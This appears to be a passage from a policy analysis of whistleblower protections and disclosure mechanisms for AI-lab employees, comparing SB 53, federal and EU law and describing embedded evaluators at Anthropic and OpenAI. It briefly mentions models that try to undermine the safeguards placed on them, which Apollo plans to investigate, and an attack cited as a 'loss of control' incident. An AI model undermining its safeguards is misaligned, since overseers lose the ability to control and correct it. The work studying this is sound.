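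Under New York law, an employee must normally make a good-faith effort to tell her employer before she goes to a public body. Exceptions include cases where she reasonably fears an imminent and serious danger, the destruction of evidence or physical harm. The state's RAISE Act, which sets safety rules for frontier developers, takes effect on 1 January 2027. From then on, breaches of those rules will also count as violations she can report.

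The New York attorney general runs an online portal for whistleblowers that accepts anonymous reports. The portal makes it easier to reach an official who can investigate, but it creates no right against retaliation. An employee who uses it still depends on section 740 for protection if her company identifies her.

### The omitted test under each law

The researcher whose company left a failed hacking test out of its published report is much better protected under SB 53 than under the older laws, provided she tells the right people. She ran the test, so assessing the risk is part of her job. She could report the omission as a misleading statement about catastrophic risk if she has reasonable cause to think a model with this ability could cause a disaster on the scale SB 53 requires. The table compares her protection under SB 53 with what the federal bill would offer if Congress passed it,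 and with what EU law would offer if she worked in Paris.

| Whom she tells | SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act | EU law, if she works in Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her manager | Protected | Probably protected | Protected |
| The California attorney general | Protected | Probably protected, but the text is unclear about state officials | Probably not |
| A federal regulator | Protected | Protected | Probably not |
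| The EU's AI Office | Not protected | Probably not | Protected |
| An outside evaluator | Not protected | Not protected | Usually not |
| A newspaper | Not protected | Not protected | Protected if officials fail to act, or in an emergency |

Under the federal bill, she would do best to describe the omission as a violation of federal consumer-protection law, because then she would not have to argue about whether the company had responded appropriately to the danger. In Paris, she could argue that the company had failed in its duty to assess and reduce systemic risks.

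The protections change if someone else finds the missing test. A product engineer who came across it in a shared folder isn't a covered employee under SB 53, but section 1102.5 would protect her if she reported the misleading statement to the attorney general without handing over trade secrets. An independent contractor would generally have neither protection in California, though the federal bill would cover him. SB 53 would not cover an evaluator from METR, and the federal bill would protect her from the developer only if Congress adopted the July amendment. The EU Directive would probably protect the contractor and the evaluator if they worked in Europe, because it covers people who learn of a breach through many kinds of work.

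The laws differ even more when nobody has lied. The researchers who found that a model could guide a novice towards a dangerous pathogen had almost no protection under California's older laws, because the company released the model openly with weak safeguards. SB 53 now covers them well, since its list of catastrophic risks includes expert-level help with a biological weapon and they don't need to allege a violation. The federal bill is broader but would protect these researchers less reliably, because the company would argue that its safeguards were an appropriate response.

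### Trade secrets and false claims

AI companies can object that whistleblower laws put their trade secrets at risk. An employee who wants to prove a model is dangerous may send an official a test log that also reveals how the company trained the model. The company would have no chance to remove the sensitive parts first. Officials' computers get hacked, and an official may later work for a competitor.

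SB 53 protects sensitive information mainly by limiting who may receive a report and what happens to it afterwards. Covered employees' reports are exempt from California's public records law, so a competitor can't request them. If the attorney general passes a report to another part of government, he must strongly consider the risk to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. The federal bill also protects only reports made to people within the company or the government, but it has no comparable rule for what officials do with them. The permitted recipients include members of Congress, who are probably more likely than a regulator to make the material public.

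Companies could also face invented or exaggerated claims. An employee who expects to be dismissed might report a doubtful danger so that her dismissal looks like retaliation. A laboratory experiment on whistleblower protection found that a rule requiring only belief led to more fraudulent reports than one requiring facts. The 90-day presumption proposed in July would make this tactic more attractive, although a company that had recorded her poor performance before she complained could probably rebut the presumption.

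SB 53 and the federal bill both use an objective standard for reports to officials. A court can ask whether someone with the employee's information could reasonably have believed the same thing, so sincere worry alone is not enough. The airline procedures that the federal bill borrows let the Department of Labor order an employee who files a frivolous or bad-faith complaint to pay up to $1,000 of the company's legal fees, a trivial sum at this level of pay. The EU instead requires member states to set dissuasive penalties for people who knowingly report false information.

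Sayidali and colleagues note that federal law has protected reports of substantial and specific dangers for decades. That record is reassuring about the wording, but it comes from civil servants, who don't hold shares in a competitor or move between rival companies. The objection about trade secrets is more serious when the law would protect public disclosure, because a training method can't be made secret again once a newspaper has printed it. The objection is weak against a confidential report that a company's summary left out a failed test, since the attorney general can check that claim without learning how the model works.

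## Other proposals for getting safety information out

SB 53 and the federal bill protect employees who report to people inside the company or in government. An employee who relies on either still risks her career on her own reading of a statute. Since 2024, insiders, researchers and some companies have proposed other arrangements. Some would give employees more places to report concerns or pay them for reporting, and others would get the information out without an employee having to report it.

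### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024), which asks for promises from companies rather than new laws. Eleven signatories worked or had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who were still at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only named signatory then working at a frontier developer. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

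The signatories want companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risk, or punish critics through equity they have already earned.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
3. It will let staff raise concerns with those bodies and in public, as long as they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
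4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

Under the third principle, one of the six engineers could write that her company's next model is too dangerous to launch. She might not be able to say why, because the company could claim the test result as a trade secret.

The fourth principle is the hardest for companies to accept, since it covers confidential information and has no explicit exception for trade secrets. The signatories agree that nobody should release such information "unnecessarily", and that employees should start with an adequate anonymous process once one exists. Until then, they want employees to remain free to go to the public. They don't define an adequate process or say who decides that it has failed. If engineers reported a concern to the board three weeks before a launch and the board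 was still looking into it on launch day, the company would say the process was still under way, even though the engineers would believe it had failed.

A company can object that the fourth principle lets every employee decide when to publish its secrets, and that nobody can take the information back if she is wrong. Companies might also respond by telling their safety researchers less. The signatories can reply that if a company builds a channel that staff trust, it can insist that they use it first. The EU's whistleblower directive works similarly, but it sets deadlines, and a court can judge whether the employee was reasonable. A company could add both to the principle, for example by promising an answer within 14 days and letting an outside arbiter settle disputes.

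OpenAI and Anthropic have since met most of the first principle, apart from mutual non-disparagement agreements. Both accept anonymous reports, but neither company's hotline sends them directly to the board or to an independent organisation. No frontier developer appears to have accepted the fourth principle, and OpenAI's policy lists leaks to the media as misconduct.

### A whistleblower office that pays rewards

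Beri and Baker propose a government office that would take tips about the whole AI industry, investigate them and pay for the useful ones. Insiders would have one obvious place to go, with staff who understand the subject. The proposal is modelled on the SEC's whistleblower programme, which pays 10% to 30% of the resulting penalty and recovered more than $4 billion in penalties between 2010 and 2023. Beri and Baker would pay AI whistleblowers a higher percentage unless the fines were very large, because some would be giving up lucrative careers. People could send tips anonymously through a lawyer or an online platform. The office could also arrange witness protection for anyone threatened with violence, and S visas, which the United States grants to some foreign informants.

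Neither SB 53 nor the EU's AI Act provides for rewards. The table shows what rewards under each law might be at the SEC's percentages. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The European column assumes that a company with a turnover of $20 billion is fined 3% of that amount.

| | SB 53, one violation at the maximum | EU-style fine of 3% of turnover |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | $1 million | $600 million |
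| Reward at 10% | $100,000 | $60 million |
| Reward at 30% | $300,000 | $180 million |
| Expected reward at 30%, if a tip has a 10% chance of leading to the fine | $30,000 | $18 million |

The largest reward under SB 53 would equal about ten weeks of average stock pay at OpenAI, or roughly a year of equity for the typical Anthropic engineer. An engineer who expected to forfeit $3 million in unvested shares would give up 100 times her expected reward.

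The European reward could exceed the $100 million signing bonuses that, according to Sam Altman, Meta offered several OpenAI staff. But regulators don't always impose the maximum fine. If the fine were a tenth as large, the expected reward would be $1.8 million, which is less than the engineer's shares are worth.

A reward that depends on a fine can also encourage employees to delay reporting, because they might earn more if the violation grows. The SEC can reduce an award if the whistleblower delayed unreasonably, and an AI office could copy that rule. The most valuable tips are harder to reward, because a warning early enough to stop a dangerous release may not lead to a fine. The office would need a separate fund to pay fixed sums for such warnings and for reports of dangers that break no law.

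The office would also need enough staff. Critics of the SEC's programme say that only 30 to 50 employees handle its roughly 25,000 tips a year, or 500 to 830 each. An AI office would receive fewer, but a claim about a model's abilities might take an expert several days to check. Beri and Baker warn against introducing very large rewards all at once, because companies might use them as a reason to resist audits. They suggest starting with a few laws and gradually adding more.

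### Independent advice and secure intake

Beri and Baker want their office to include advisers whom an insider could ask, before reporting anything, whether she has reasonable cause to suspect a violation. Beri and Baker think distress often affects whistleblowers' decisions. Kesselheim and colleagues interviewed 26 drug-company whistleblowers, and half had stress-related health problems, such as panic attacks and insomnia.

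Private groups already offer some of this help. The AI Whistleblower Initiative helps insiders put questions to independent experts. This works because an expert can often judge a situation without knowing where it arose. The researcher whose company left out a failed hacking test can ask, without naming the company, the model or the technique, "If a model broke into a realistic copy of a hospital network in half of its attempts, should the developer's safety report mention it?"

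Even this question reveals something, since an expert may know which two companies are about to release a model. She can hide the real figure by asking about success rates of 5%, 50% and 95%, then checking where her result falls. But the expert answers the question as she frames it. Without seeing the test log, the expert won't notice if the copy of the network had a flaw that made it easy to break into. She could show the log to a lawyer if she suspects a violation of law, but few lawyers could understand it.

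Psst, a nonprofit that supports people with concerns about technology companies and governments, addresses the fear of being the only one to speak. An insider can leave an encrypted account in its digital safe, and Psst looks for other people with the same concern. Suppose each of the six engineers has a 2% chance of speaking out alone. The chance that at least one does so is then about 11%. If each had a 30% chance of leaving an account that stayed closed until a second one arrived, the chance of at least two accounts would be 58%. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that colleagues decide independently, which they don't, but the example illustrates why a safe could bring out information that nobody would volunteer alone.

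Companies can object that a private group has no duty to protect their secrets, and that hackers will want whatever it stores. Encryption reduces the risk of theft, and an insider who asks a well-phrased hypothetical question gives the group nothing worth stealing. It is harder to protect the insider herself, because her employer can still dismiss her, perhaps for the way she sought advice.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) suggests giving a dissenter a surrogate who argues her case while she stays anonymous. The process would have to resolve the dispute, whereas an ordinary hotline only records it. The report is about a hypothetical government project to build human-level AI, but a company could adopt the idea. A surrogate with technical training could answer reviewers' questions immediately, though in a small team the manager might still guess whom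 the surrogate represents.

### A government clearing house for dangerous capabilities

People who find flaws in software often report them to a coordinator, who alerts the companies that can fix them before the flaws become public. A government clearing house could do the same for dangerous abilities in AI models. Developers, evaluators and independent researchers would send it their findings, and its staff would judge how serious each one was and pass it to whoever could prepare for the danger.

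If the six engineers' company reported that its model could break into well-defended networks, the clearing house could tell the makers of the network software which kind of weakness the model exploits. They would have a month to repair it before the launch. The company would not need to reveal to competitors how it trained the model, and criminals would not learn of the weakness early. There is no such quick fix for a pathogen, but health agencies could use the time to stock tests and tighten checks on companies that sell synthetic DNA.

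Speed matters for such an office, and Hastings-Woodhouse describes a precedent. In 1959 the American government created an emergency channel for intelligence about urgent threats. Within a year, it cut the time critical reports took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than an hour.

A clearing house removes the need to find the right official, but someone still has to send the report, and companies have competitive reasons not to. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of very large models to share safety test results with the government, until the Trump administration revoked it in January 2025. Any new duty would need a clear definition of a dangerous capability. If the definition is vague, some companies will report everything to avoid liability, making it hard for the clearing house's staff to find the serious cases, while others will decide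 that their results don't qualify.

One objection to a clearing house is that a central collection of dangerous findings would attract spies. The clearing house can limit this risk by collecting descriptions of a weakness without working instructions. Another objection is that a government might keep a useful hacking method for its own attacks. This is harder to rule out, though a government would have more trouble keeping a method to itself if civilian agencies and software makers received the same report.

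### Short answers to an outside verifier

Some proposals would have employees tell an outsider only enough to show where to look. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists six ways countries could check that others were keeping to an agreement on AI, including staff interviews and whistleblower programmes with a narrow scope. Both are easier to start than monitoring AI chips, which needs technology that doesn't exist yet.

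A verifier could protect trade secrets by limiting how much each employee may say. Everyone on a team would meet the verifier alone and answer ten fixed yes-or-no questions, such as "Has the company left a dangerous test result out of a report to the government?" Ten such answers carry ten bits of information, so an employee can send at most 1,024 different messages. A page of text takes about 24,000 bits, and a large model's weights take trillions, so nobody could pass on a training method this way. Because everyone on the team meets the verifier, doing so wouldn't mark anyone as a whistleblower.

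A yes answer proves little on its own, because the person giving it may be mistaken or hold a grudge. But it gives the verifier a reason to demand the records, which can settle the question. The scheme therefore works only if the verifier has a right to see those records.

Baker and colleagues warn that such methods depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. If six people know and each has a 70% chance of lying to the verifier, the chance that at least one tells the truth is 1 − 0.7⁶, or 88%. If only two know, it falls to 51%. A company with something to hide could respond by telling fewer people, which would make its safety work worse.

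### Duties to report in place of whistleblowers

All these proposals depend on an employee deciding to speak, and most expose her to some risk. Many people think safety shouldn't depend on that. The "Right to Warn" letter describes insiders as a stopgap "so long as there is no effective government oversight". If the law required companies to report every dangerous test result, and auditors checked that they did, a regulator would receive the six engineers' finding in a routine report.

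Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that technical teams on a government AI project report at regular intervals, each time the computing power behind a model grows by a set amount, and whenever a model shows an ability on a set list. She would set the threshold for a report well below the level at which the project must stop, so that leaders have time to act. A regulator could impose similar rules on companies.

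However, a company that hides a result from the public can also hide it from a regulator, and an auditor may not know which test log to ask for. Beri and Baker see whistleblower programmes as a way to make other rules work better, because an insider can reveal a false report. A reporting duty would leave fewer cases that need a whistleblower. Like SB 53's transparency rules, it would also make whistleblowing safer in the remaining cases, because leaving out a test would be a violation that an insider could report.

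Governments can also get information by suing. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal records, but usually long after the events. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026. The state's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

### What came of the pledges on embedded evaluators

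An embedded evaluator works inside a company with some of an employee's access but answers to another organisation. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in such evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would give them "employee-like access". The two companies have since acted quite differently.

Both first tried to keep significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic then became more flexible. On 15 October it announced that six METR employees had desks, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk-assessment teams. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the six evaluators as they would with a colleague. The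 six are kept apart even from METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which government examiners work inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. One important difference is that a bank can't choose its examiners or dismiss them.

Anthropic gives other evaluators less access. It plans three tiers, and evaluators in the lowest need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is in the lowest tier.

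OpenAI announced its own programme a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's published terms are the most detailed. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo says it will investigate whether models try to undermine the safeguards placed on them or on their successors.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
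|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages them | With staff whom OpenAI has approved; Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone else |
| What the company may withhold | Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Information it withholds for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons |
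| Control over publication | No veto, but redactions in narrow categories set in advance | Redaction of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| What evaluators may say about the limits | They can publicly dispute redactions | They can explain how the limits affect their conclusions |

Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can say publicly that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes these terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. He welcomes the choice of partners and notes that OpenAI did this voluntarily, but concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's pledge.

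In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that none of the four evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work. She thinks only two of them can really talk to staff. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to people it hasn't approved.

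METR's role at OpenAI is also smaller than its role at Anthropic. It will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledged that this is less than METR had proposed, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the acknowledgement comes from OpenAI's own announcement.

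#### What METR could publish about Anthropic

METR's reports of 5 November give an early indication of what outsiders can learn from close access. They come from a separate project with similar publication terms that began before the September pledge. METR found that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

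METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but said that the details were commercially sensitive and would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. The second reason is a real safety concern, but it protects the same secrets as the first, and readers can't tell how much of the redacted evidence it covers.

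METR could still disagree with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had judged that a section of an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. A company with a veto over its evaluators might well have blocked both statements.

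#### Whether the evaluators are independent

Anthropic and OpenAI choose who evaluates them, and an evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that critics compare this to the conflicts of interest in accounting and think only state regulation will work. METR takes no money from AI companies, which reduces the conflict. Goodfire's position is more awkward because OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion, and OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience for its work.

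Evaluators also need time. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Apollo's four months should allow a more careful investigation.

An embedded evaluator could let an employee share information in ordinary conversation instead of leaking it. If the researcher with the missing hacking test worked at Anthropic, she could tell METR's team about it. The company has authorised such conversations, so she would probably not breach her NDA, and METR could report that a published assessment had left out a bad result. At OpenAI, if she weren't on the approved list, Apollo would have to involve the company before listening to her. Korbak's account of being fired over how he had talked to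 METR might also discourage her. At either company she would be relying on her employer's permission rather than on SB 53.
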